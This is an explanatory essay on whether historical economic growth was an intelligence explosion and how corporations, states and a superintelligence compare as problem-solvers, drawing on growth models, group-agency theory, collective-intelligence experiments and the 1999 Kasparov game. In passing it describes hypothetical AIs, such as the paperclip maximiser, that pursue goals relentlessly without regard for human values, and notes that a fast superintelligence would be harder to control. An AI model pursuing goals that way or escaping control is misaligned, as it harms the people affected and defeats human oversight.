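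On present evidence, a series of exponential episodes and a single hyperbola describe past growth about equally well. Hanson's comparison seems to favour the episodes, since his four exponentials missed the data by 1.8 per cent on average and his best hyperbola by 10 per cent. But the exponentials had eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has three, and his hyperbola did not allow for shocks. In Roodman's simulated histories, which include shocks, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The AI researcher Paul Christiano added, in a reply to Garfinkel, that the figures after 1500, the only reliable ones, show continuous acceleration and fit three exponentials terribly. Choosing between the two descriptions would not settle what happens next, because a sequence of ever-faster modes also leads to a singularity if it continues, while a one-off transition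 predicts nothing further.

### The end of the acceleration

The recent figures are much better, and they show that growth has stopped speeding up. Alexander plotted the doubling time of the world economy and found that it shortened through most of history and stopped shortening around 1960. One reader objected that his graph counted years back from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, so a later reference year would bring the recent points much nearer to the old trend. The criticism is fair, but a graph with output on the horizontal axis needs no reference year and shows the same halt.

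In the most advanced economies, the acceleration ended sooner. Income per person there rose ever faster for centuries, but since 1900 it has grown at about 2 per cent a year with no sign of speeding up, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Shalizi's date of 1918 therefore has better support than he gave it. Total world output kept accelerating for another half-century because population growth was still speeding up and some poorer countries were catching up.

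The usual explanation for the later halt is that the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries develop, broke the loop between population and technology. The economist Oded Galor argues that technology raised the value of skills, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

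This explains the slowdown in total output well, but it doesn't explain as well why income per person has grown so steadily in the leading economies. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at an average of 1.7 per cent. If new ideas simply grew with the number of people, a fourfold fall in population growth should have slowed income growth at least somewhat. Perhaps a rising share of researchers in the population made up for ideas getting harder to find. Roodman thinks that economists have no theory of steady growth as natural as their theory of acceleration, and that the steady growth could be temporary.

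### How much of the growth was intelligence?

Total output can accelerate without anybody becoming better at solving problems. Roodman shows this with a version of his model that has separate inputs for technology, capital, population and education. He assumes that each technical advance makes the next one harder, but output still explodes because it feeds every input and the inputs reinforce one another. For most of history, growth in world output came mostly from population growth. When Roodman fitted his equation to income per person instead, it failed badly, and the median simulated history exploded by 6600 BCE.

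England's unusually good records suggest that the growth due to better methods was modest. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated productivity from wages and population between 1250 and 1870, allowing for the way plagues raised wages. They found no productivity growth before 1600, then growth of 2 per cent per decade until 1800 and 5 per cent per decade from 1810 to 1860. At these rates, productivity in 1860 was a little less than double its level in 1600.

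Much of the faster growth in output during the industrial revolution, Bouscasse and colleagues conclude, came from the falling importance of land. With invented numbers, suppose that population grows by 1 per cent a year, productivity by 0.2 per cent, and the supply of land not at all. If land accounts for half of production, output grows by 0.7 per cent a year, because each extra worker has less land to work with. If the share of land falls to a quarter, output grows by 0.95 per cent. Growth has risen by a third, and the flow of new ideas hasn't changed. (Someone did have to invent the industries that needed little land, so the division is not perfectly clean.)

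Productivity figures probably understate invention because they poorly measure the value of new goods, such as the telegram, which no amount of money could have bought in 1700. DeLong once added a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman left this out because goods had also improved between 800 and 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

*"Slouching Towards Utopia" and "The Long 20th Century"* gives DeLong's estimate that the world's stock of useful ideas is worth about 22 times what it was in 1870. That figure is the ninefold rise in average income multiplied by the square root of the sixfold rise in population. Counting population makes some sense, because it takes better ideas to keep more people equally well off on the same planet, but using the square root is a judgement. Leaving population out would give 9, and counting it fully would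 give 54, which is the growth in total output.

Only part of the record can count as growth in problem-solving ability. A new design for a steam engine counts, but the coal it burns and the hundredth engine of the same design do not. Telegraphs and filing systems count, although they are capital, because they help people solve problems together. Population counts only where people can exchange ideas. Peoples on separate continents invented farming independently, so adding up their numbers overstates what they could do jointly. This removes most of the ten-thousand-year curve, and Garfinkel suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of innovation in early growth.

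The main remaining evidence is the growth of productivity over the last four centuries. But productivity reflects a stock of solutions, which can grow even if people get no better at finding them. The rate at which new solutions arrive is better evidence of ability. In England that rate, measured by productivity growth, rose from zero to 0.2 per cent a year and then to 0.5. DeLong's index has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, though it covers the whole world and uses a different method. The last increase came with laboratories and firms whose purpose was to invent.

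There was an intelligence explosion of a kind, if "intelligence" includes a society's ability to solve problems and if a feedback loop still counts as an explosion after its pace has levelled off. It was far smaller than the growth in output and took about three centuries. Even between 1810 and 1860, when productivity rose 5 per cent a decade, a person could have lived through ten years without noticing the change.

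## Are corporations and states intelligent in their own right?

Some corporations and states are agents in their own right, in the sense that they form judgments and pursue goals that nobody could infer by looking at each member separately. It is much harder to show that they are intelligent in their own right. Small groups outperform individuals at many mental tasks, but often for reasons that don't require a group mind. Most of the experiments also used groups of six people or fewer.

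The distinction matters to whether an intelligence explosion has been under way for centuries, because England's productivity could have risen without its organisations getting better at thinking.

### Artificial men and slow AIs

People compared organisations to thinking machines before computers existed. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes likened the heart to a spring, the nerves to strings and the joints to wheels, and asked why a machine that moves itself should not be said to have artificial life. He then described the state as an "Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than a natural one, which people build to protect themselves.

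David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023), a history of states, corporations and AI, starts from Hobbes's account of the state. The historian George Dyson had read Hobbes's state as a distributed artificial brain. Runciman disagrees, because Hobbes never gave the state any intelligence of its own. Like a watch, it moves without thinking, and its power comes from coordinating the movements of many people. Hobbes thought that groups tend to be stupider than their members. Writing during civil and religious war, he preferred a monarch to an assembly, even though the monarch might be an idiot, because the machinery of state was supposed to work whoever was in charge. Runciman says the state has "superagency", meaning that its decisions have far larger effects than a person's but are no wiser.

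Runciman calls the spread of modern states and corporations "the First Singularity". Like Shalizi, he is referring to the transformation of human life over the last few centuries. He adds that it spread because modern states and corporations follow a blueprint that works with very different people in very different places, such as Denmark and South Korea, whereas ancient institutions were hard to transplant. But he describes this as a growth in the power to act, so a reader could accept his whole account and still deny that anything became more intelligent.

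The science fiction writer Charles Stross went further in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave in Leipzig in December 2017. He said that people developed artificial intelligence between 1553 and 1844, as the "very old, very slow AI's we call corporations". In 1844, a British law let anyone register a company for a fee, where founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross pointed out that corporations are legally persons, have goals and a life cycle, and can replace any employee, much as a body replaces its cells. A typical large American corporation lasted about 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 today, mostly because other corporations buy it.

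Stross compared corporations to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually turns all the metal in the solar system into them. A brewery's overt goal is to make beer, but it also has to bring in money or it will go bust, and when selling beer is not enough, it may lobby for favourable laws. He applied the same idea to the network of car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers, which together reshaped towns and laws around the car. About one and a quarter million people die on the roads each year.

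This describes well how organisations can go on doing harm that few of their members want, but it is weaker evidence that they are intelligent. A bee colony, which Stross also mentioned, outlives its members and pursues goals too. He was inconsistent about what corporations maximise, naming revenue in one place and shareholders' returns in another. The two can conflict, because a firm can increase its revenue by selling at a loss. He did not see corporations as an early stage of an intelligence explosion. He dismissed the singularity as a religious idea and offered slow AI as a better guide to the future.

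### Chiang's essay and Alexander's reply

Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, had made a similar comparison that same month, and Boing Boing (2017) grouped the two writers together in its report of Stross's talk. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) began with Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries that ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a machine could solve problems beyond any human but never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that machines without such insight already surround us, and "we just call them corporations". He granted that the people who run corporations are capable of insight, but argued that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

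Scott Alexander answered early in 2018 on the blog Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted much of the comparison, agreeing that evolution, corporations and a future superintelligence all push relentlessly towards goals that aren't human. He wrote that everyone at Facebook knows friends enjoy meeting in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He rejected the inference that fears about AI are therefore misplaced. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argued, but that doesn't mean that stars are the real fusion plants or that engineers will never build one.

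He also objected to Chiang's diagnosis that technology billionaires had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Chalmers, he said, had written about the fear before the billionaires did. Even if the billionaires had started it, he argued, the faults of people who worry about a danger don't tell us whether the danger exists. Hollywood's record of sexual harassment, for example, has no bearing on whether the global warming its celebrities campaign about is real.

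Several readers replied in the comments that Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires give for fearing AI. That argument holds even if AI is dangerous too. One reader added that the two dangers are connected, because corporations pursuing money are the most likely to build a powerful AI. Chiang's later remarks fit the readers' interpretation of his argument. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he told an interviewer that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

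The defence is right about most of the essay, which ends with a plea for companies to behave better. But Chiang also wrote that the billionaires' fears are probably genuine and that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". Alexander's reply answers that sentence well. If anything, the comparison slightly supports the fears. Corporations already show that a system can contain a great deal of knowledge about what people value and often not act on it, even when every part of it is human.

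### A court that disagrees with its judges

Stross and Chiang argued from resemblance. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue more rigorously that an organisation can be an agent in its own right (a "group agent"). Their argument starts from a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses the example of three judges who have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

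| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. If the court votes only on the verdict, the defendant wins by two votes to one. But one majority thinks there was a valid contract, and another thinks the defendant breached it. A court that followed the majority on all three questions would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable for breaking it. To avoid the contradiction, the court can vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think the defendant isn't.

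With three premises, a group that votes on each one can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose that three employees own a company and consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so if the company decides by voting on the premises, it will buy the guard.

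The same thing can happen over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September they have to decide whether to cut other spending, and the majority at that meeting may oppose the cuts that the earlier votes imply. If the party follows the majority each time, it can end up with a set of promises that no government could keep all at once. A party that wants voters to take it seriously will sometimes have to overrule its current members to stay consistent with its earlier positions.

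List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered any group that has to judge at least two separate propositions and the combination of the two. No procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for every combination of rational opinions that the members might hold;
- it gives every member the same weight;
- it settles each proposition by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that proposition;
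- it always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments, including whatever follows from them.

A group that wants to stay consistent therefore has to give up one of the other conditions. It could let a dictator decide every question, but then its members would no longer have equal weight. Most organisations instead let their judgment on one question depend on votes about other questions, as the court does when it votes on premises.

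This shows that a group's judgment need not match its members' votes on the same question. The group still depends on its members, because anyone who knew all the judges' opinions and the court's procedure could work out the verdict. The members can also exploit the procedure. Suppose the court votes on premises and Judge 1, who believes the defendant isn't liable, dishonestly votes that there was no valid contract. That premise now fails by two votes to one, and the defendant is found not liable. An observer has to know what Judge 1 wanted to understand this verdict, so treating the court as a single reasoner would be misleading.

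List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defends the wider claim that group agents are real. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its environment to pursue them. He argues that we have provisional grounds to believe in whatever our best theories can't do without. Economists explain firms as agents with beliefs and goals, and scholars of international relations explain states the same way. A crowd on a street doesn't qualify, and neither do workers on strike, because we can explain what they do person by person.

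List describes group agents as a special case of AI, with social instead of electronic hardware. This is close to Stross's claim, but List also defines what counts as an agent. Animals and fairly simple robots can meet his definition, so meeting it doesn't require much intelligence. List discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987 and killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks the company itself should bear responsibility in such cases. If he is right, the company was an agent despite being strikingly incompetent. Measuring competence requires a different kind of test, such as Yudkowsky's test of whether outsiders can see better moves than the ones an organisation makes.

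Agency also does not imply experience. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2016) treated consciousness as a separate question and tentatively concluded that group agents lack it, so a state could declare war without experiencing anything. He drew on a theory that ties consciousness to how tightly a system integrates information.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor called general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They assigned 699 people at random to 192 groups of two to five. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming,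 moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources. They then repeated the exercise with the other 152 groups.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in their scores. If the five tasks had nothing in common, the leading factor would account for about 20 per cent, or somewhat more by chance in a sample of 40 groups. The result is evidence of a shared ability, but over half of the variation was specific to particular tasks. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that the factor also helped to predict performance on new tasks, with a correlation of 0.52 for checkers against a computer and 0.28 for architectural design. Squaring these correlations shows that the factor explains 27 per cent of the variation in performance at checkers and only 8 per cent in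 design.

A group's score correlated only weakly, at about 0.15, with the average intelligence of its members. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes and when they took turns speaking more equally. Groups with more women also did better, because the women scored higher on the eye test.

Later work has made the finding less secure. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 test of the same idea, cites experiments by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. If that is right, the "collective" factor may just be individual intelligence added up. The eye test is also a questionable measure, because many people score near the top. The most awkward evidence comes from *g versus c*, a 2021 meta-analysis of 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Only seven of the samples came from researchers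 with no ties to Woolley and her co-authors. Every independent attempt to reproduce the factor failed at least in part, while all those by affiliated researchers succeeded.

Some of those successes are respectable. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014) used a new set of tasks, and the leading factor explained 49 per cent of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41 per cent among groups that communicated only by text. A larger reanalysis in 2021 by Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, also supported the factor. But more data from the same circle of researchers can't explain why others have trouble finding the effect.

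Even a perfectly reliable factor would not settle the main question, because it compares groups only with other groups and could exist even if every group did worse than its best member. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* summarises several older experiments that compared groups with individuals directly. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved far more of them. In 1924 Gordon asked people to estimate an object's weight, and found that the average of a group's estimates was more accurate than the individual ones and improved as the group grew. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had people play a version of twenty questions, and groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

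Much of this advantage is arithmetic. If each person independently has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, and everyone recognises the right answer when they hear it, a group of four will solve it 76 per cent of the time, because all four fail only 24 per cent of the time. Averaging helps in a similar way. If a hundred people are each typically wrong by 10 grams and their errors are unrelated, their average will typically be wrong by about 1 gram, even if none of them knows about the others. Shaw's results also point to something closer to joint thought, because people seem to be better at spotting each other's mistakes than their own. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

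None of these experiments involved anything like a corporation. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors can, because its staff have spent decades learning different things. Strangers in a laboratory can't reproduce that in an afternoon. AI Impacts left open which tasks large organisations do much better than one person, and whether they are still below human level on some.

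### Kasparov versus the World

A 1999 chess game gives some idea of what happens when thousands of people decide together. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played White against "the World" in a game sponsored by Microsoft. Each side had 24 hours per move. Anyone could vote on the World's reply, and the World played the move with the most votes. According to Microsoft, more than 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and about 50,000 from more than 75 countries took part.

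Many of the voters were not good at chess. On one move, 2.4 per cent of them chose something illegal, and moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got 10 per cent of the vote. Bad votes did less harm than one might expect because they were spread across many moves. If 2,500 people chose at random among thirty legal moves, each move would get about 83 votes, while another 2,500 people split equally between two expert recommendations would add 1,250 votes to each. This kind of vote filters out bad moves, but it can't produce a better move than the best one proposed.

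The better moves came from how the World team organised its analysis. Microsoft set up a public forum and appointed four strong teenage players as advisers. Most of the experts ignored the forum. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old adviser who had recently become the US women's champion, read it closely, picked out the best ideas and corresponded with strong players elsewhere. She also built a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each line. Contributors could see which lines had failed and which still needed work, so thousands of people didn't have to repeat each other's efforts.

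On move 10, Krush proposed a queen move that nobody had tried in that position, which Kasparov later called an important contribution to chess. From then until move 50, the World played her recommendation every time, even when the other three advisers disagreed. Stronger players began sending their ideas through her, including Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster from a Russian chess club that had been publishing its own commentary. Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning and had put more energy into this game than into any other.

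The organisation broke down in the endgame. On move 51 the World played a move that Krush had advised against, apparently after someone found a way to cast extra votes. Exhaustive computer analysis later showed that the position was still a draw and the losing mistake came on move 54. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist helping to coordinate the endgame analysis, had first suggested that move. The collaboration failed again over move 58, and the World resigned after move 62.

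The physicist Michael Nielsen sees the game as a triumph of collective thought. None of the World's contributors was as strong as Kasparov, and their average was far below him, yet together they played better than perhaps anyone in history except Kasparov at his best, even though they held their discussions in public and Kasparov read them. Nielsen concludes that a large group can solve creative problems beyond any of its members if it has a shared store of analysis and someone who can draw the contributions together. That person doesn't have to be the strongest player. Krush, who filled this role, was rated 300 to 400 points below Kasparov, so she would normally expect to score only 9 to 15 per cent against him.

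Kasparov thought he was really playing against Krush and her management company, with the rest of the world following along. A strong amateur who took part remembered that by move 18 he had stopped reading the other advisers, because he knew whose move everyone would vote for. Other chess players point out that with a day for each move, people can look up openings and try out variations on a board, which takes away much of Kasparov's advantage in memory and calculation. One of them would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters analysing together to beat him under those conditions. Thousands of people also spent four months on the game and still lost to one man, though he too had advisers and a computer.

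The sceptics are probably right that most voters contributed very little. But Krush denied that her circle had done all the work, and said that ideas from unexpected people had sometimes decided her analysis. Her team seems to have worked more like a well-run research department than a crowd, with a small staff taking suggestions from a large public. In an earlier match, the former champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat a World team that had no comparable way to coordinate. That was a single game against a different opponent, so it proves little, but it suggests that having many voters was not enough.

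## How would one superintelligence compare with a corporation or state as a thinker?

A superintelligence would answer faster than any organisation made up only of people, and its best ideas would be better than the organisation's. The organisation could still cover many subjects and do a lot of work in a day. But hardly any organisation now relies only on people. A company or government department that runs a superhuman system gets most of that system's abilities, and loses speed mainly where a person has to approve the result.

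Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared corporations with a superintelligence one ability at a time. He concluded that corporations are superhuman in some ways and less capable than a single person in others. For simplicity, he assumed that corporations don't use AI. The last column of the table drops that assumption.

| | Organisation of people without AI | One superintelligence | Organisation that runs one |
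|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Wide, divided among specialists | Wide, within one system | Widest |
| Best idea | As good as a member can have | Better than any person's | As good as the system's |
| Recognising a good idea | Depends on the people in charge | Depends on the system's own judgement | Depends on people, unless a machine can check |
| Throughput (work done per day) | High | High, and grows with hardware | High, until people have to check the work |
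| Latency (delay before a response) | Minutes to years | Possibly seconds | The system's delay plus any wait for approval |
| Copying | Has to train each new member | Can copy everything it knows | Can copy the system but not the staff |
| Internal agreement | Often poor | Probably better | Staff may disagree with each other and with the system |

### Breadth

Specialisation makes a group's intelligence broader than a person's, but not higher. A rocket company can employ one person who understands engines, another who understands aerodynamics and a third who understands electronics. Together they design a better rocket than any of them could alone, because nobody is that good at so many things. On engines, though, the company is only about as good as its engine designers.

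It also does little for a task that can't be divided. Miles's example was a company that had to win at the strategy game StarCraft. It would hire the best player it could find and would play exactly as well as that player. Several fairly good players sharing control of one army would still lose to one very good player. Miles chose StarCraft because people could still beat computers at it. That is out of date, since DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in 2019, but his point about teams still holds because it concerns only people. He also cited Kasparov's win over the World, but the World team played far above the level of its members, so the game supports his point less than he supposed.

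A single system that knew every subject could combine ideas from different fields without two specialists having to find each other first. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to create a great deal of value by finding connections that no person or organisation has had the time to notice. Something like this happened in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points, among a given number on a plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. The model found a counterexample using ideas from a distant part of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

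Organisations have some knowledge that a machine can't easily acquire. Nobody has written down which supplier delivers on time or which official will block a proposal, so a new system would have to learn such things from the staff.

### The best of a thousand ideas

For tasks that need one good idea, a team can ask everyone for a suggestion and keep the best. Miles built a simple model of this. Each person's idea gets a quality score drawn from a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. Miles assumes that the team always recognises its best idea and that each idea is independent of the others.

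The expected best score is then 100 + 20*m*, where *m* is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve. *m* has no simple exact formula. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern compares several ways to compute it and gets 0.564 for two draws and about 6.45 for ten billion. For up to a hundred million draws, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* closely approximates *m* as (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, where *n* is the number of draws.

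| People | *m* | Expected best idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 6.41 | 228 |

Miles gave lower figures in his video: 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. Those would require a standard deviation of between 10 and 12, not 20. Teams do better under the correct figures, but the returns still diminish steeply. Going from one person to a thousand adds 65 points, while going from a thousand to the whole of humanity, eight million times as many people, adds only another 63.

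Improving the quality of thinkers makes more difference than adding more of them. Suppose an AI system's ideas score 130 on average, with the same spread as people's. One of its ideas would be about as good as the best idea from ten people. The best of a thousand of its ideas would score about 195, which would take roughly half a million people to match.

How much this matters depends on the value of a point, which the model doesn't define. If an idea that scores 20 points higher is ten times as valuable, an idea at the level expected from a hundred people is worth more than 300 average ones, so a company that hires a hundred people to find one idea has spent its money well. Miles's conclusion that large teams gain little from their size therefore holds for scores but not necessarily for profits or scientific progress.

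### Shared blind spots

Miles said his model overrates organisations partly because it treats people's ideas as independent. Colleagues read the same books and learn from the same teachers, so when one of them misses something, the others probably will too.

The model can include this by giving the scores of any two people's ideas a correlation of *r*, which makes the expected best 100 + 20*m*√(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand people can expect a best idea of 146 instead of 165, and about 56 independent thinkers could expect the same 146. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected best is 125 for a hundred people and 132 for a thousand. These last two figures happen to be close to the ones Miles gave for people who think independently.

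Even mathematicians share assumptions, though thousands of them work on the same questions in many countries with little central direction. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people probably made little progress on Erdős's conjecture because they believed it was true. Presumably few of them spent much time looking for a counterexample. Quanta Magazine also describes an object that AI helped to find, although an influential 1996 paper had asserted that it couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Its mistake seems to have discouraged a whole field for thirty years, and adding more mathematicians who trusted the paper would not have helped.

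### Recognising the best idea

Miles's other caveat is that somebody has to recognise the best idea. People can often judge a solution more easily than they can find one, but not always. Anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, but a person needs much the same skill as the designer to see from the drawings that it will explode.

Miles's example of an idea that people would reject comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that a commentator took it for a mistake, but it did much to win the game. Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 players with that chance each proposed a move, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would propose it, but it would lose heavily in a vote. Miles concluded that a company playing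 Go would never make the move, even if an employee suggested it.

Google estimated that Lee's 78th move in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and it won him the game. So a person can find a move as unlikely as AlphaGo's, at least when playing alone, without having to persuade a committee.

Even without such extreme cases, poor judgement wastes much of a team's talent. If managers' ratings of ideas have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' real quality, the idea they choose from a thousand will score 132 on average, compared with 165 for the best one. Gwern calculates that with a hundred candidates, the correlation must be about 0.91 for the top-rated one to have a 50 per cent chance of being the best. He adds that this sounds worse than it is, since the one chosen will usually still be very good.

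Recognition matters even more when a discovery takes several steps. AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Suppose the theory required five ideas in a row, and one physicist in a hundred would have had each of them. If the ten thousand can recognise each right step when somebody takes it, they are almost certain to complete the theory. If they can't recognise the right steps until all five are in place, each physicist has a 1 in 10 billion chance of completing it alone, and the chance that any of them will is about one in a million.

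### Throughput and latency

"Fast" can mean high throughput, where a system finishes a lot of work in a given time, or low latency, where each piece of work comes back quickly. A disk sent by post delivers a huge amount of data, but none of it arrives until the next day. An old dial-up connection delivers the first few words at once but might take weeks to send everything on the disk.

Corporations and states can do a lot of work at once but can be slow to finish any one task. A tax office handles millions of returns a year and may take months to answer one letter. Adding staff increases total output when the work can be divided, as when ten people each add up a tenth of a list of numbers, but it helps little when each step needs the result of the one before. If a tenth of a project has to happen in strict order, no number of people can finish it more than ten times faster than one person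 could. According to AISafety.info, no company could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second per move.

A superintelligence could have both high throughput and low latency. Miles thought this was one of the most important differences, since the slowness of corporations is part of what makes them fairly easy to control. Even a government can sometimes react quickly enough to deal with a company, but nobody has had to regulate something that thinks as broadly as a corporation and responds in seconds.

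The AI mathematics of 2026 gives some idea of what the combination looks like. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Zvi (2026), *New Math from OpenAI*, one model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' computing for each solution it found. If that means three hours of running time, one copy would have needed about 46 days to find one solution for each family, leaving aside its failures. With 372 copies, the same work would take an afternoon. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions to an earlier batch of ten problems at roughly $2,000.

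### Copying and agreement

A company can't copy its best engineer. It can hire someone similar and spend years training them, but when the engineer retires, the company will still lose some of what the engineer knows. AI Impacts points out that human beings have no division between software and hardware. AI systems do have one, so an AI system's owner can copy everything it has learned onto another machine.

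Copying a system increases its throughput much more than it improves its best idea, because the copies are likely to have the same ideas. If a thousand copies of the system that averages 130 have ideas with a correlation of 0.9, their expected best is about 150, compared with 195 for a thousand independent systems of the same quality. Their owner could reduce the correlation by giving them different information or methods, as a research director might hire people from different schools.

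Copies that start with the same goals and knowledge should find it easier to agree than a cabinet or a board of directors does. They might avoid some of the contradictions that List and Pettit found in groups that vote. But copies that work on different tasks will learn different things, and then they too will need a procedure for settling disagreements. Their agreement also isn't good evidence that they are right. A committee that argues for longer may find a mistake that the copies all miss. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

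### Can outsiders see a better move?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's test of superintelligence is efficiency, which can be judged without scoring each ability. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient relative to you if it never makes a real mistake that you can systematically predict. It is epistemically efficient if you can't predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low, and instrumentally efficient if you can't think of a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chooses.

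Compared with an ordinary player, a modern chess program passes the test within chess. If it makes a move that looks foolish to the player, the player has probably missed something. Prices in heavily traded markets come close to passing the test for beliefs. If someone claims to be able to reliably predict that a large company's shares will rise 10 per cent next month, there is good reason to doubt them.

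People don't assume that a corporation has already found its best strategy. A critic who says that a company could make 10 per cent more money by changing its strategy may well be right. Arbital's evidence is that share prices commonly jump when a company dismisses its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors have considered a mistake for years.

Such mistakes can last even though investors could make money by correcting them. Suppose a company's shares are worth £80 under a bad chief executive and would be worth £100 under a competent one. An investor who buys at £80 has paid a fair price for the company as it is, and gains nothing unless the board acts. A rich investor could try to buy enough shares to force a change, but shareholders who guess the plan will hold out for nearly £100, leaving little profit. Investors can therefore know of a better strategy while the company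 continues with a worse one. However, a company fails the test only if outsiders could regularly identify its mistakes beforehand.

Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. Efficiency is a very high bar. According to Arbital, chess programs far stronger than any human were still not efficient relative to the best human analysts, who could sometimes find a better move. A program can fail this test and still beat everyone alive at chess, so a corporation's failure doesn't show that it is no better than a person. One reader objected on the same page that hardly any argument about the dangers of AI needs a system smarter than people in every way. A system can be dangerous or very useful long before that.

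Whether a thinker is epistemically efficient also depends on who is looking for its mistakes. A commenter on the AI Impacts page made this point, and suggested that markets may beat corporations because they combine the knowledge of many more people. A state's weather service is efficient relative to someone without training, who can't say in which direction tomorrow's forecast will be wrong. A rival forecasting centre might well know that the service underestimates rain in the hills. But being efficient relative to an amateur on one subject is much easier than being efficient relative to all of humanity on every subject, which is what Yudkowsky expects of a superintelligence.

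### When the organisation runs the AI

Miles's comparison is weakest where it assumes that corporations don't use AI. A company playing Go in 2026 would run a Go program and play the strange move, because its managers have learned to trust the program. The same is true of StarCraft. If a company owns a superintelligence and follows its advice, the company's best idea on any task it delegates is the superintelligence's best idea. The company also keeps everything it had before, including its staff's unwritten knowledge, its money and its legal standing.

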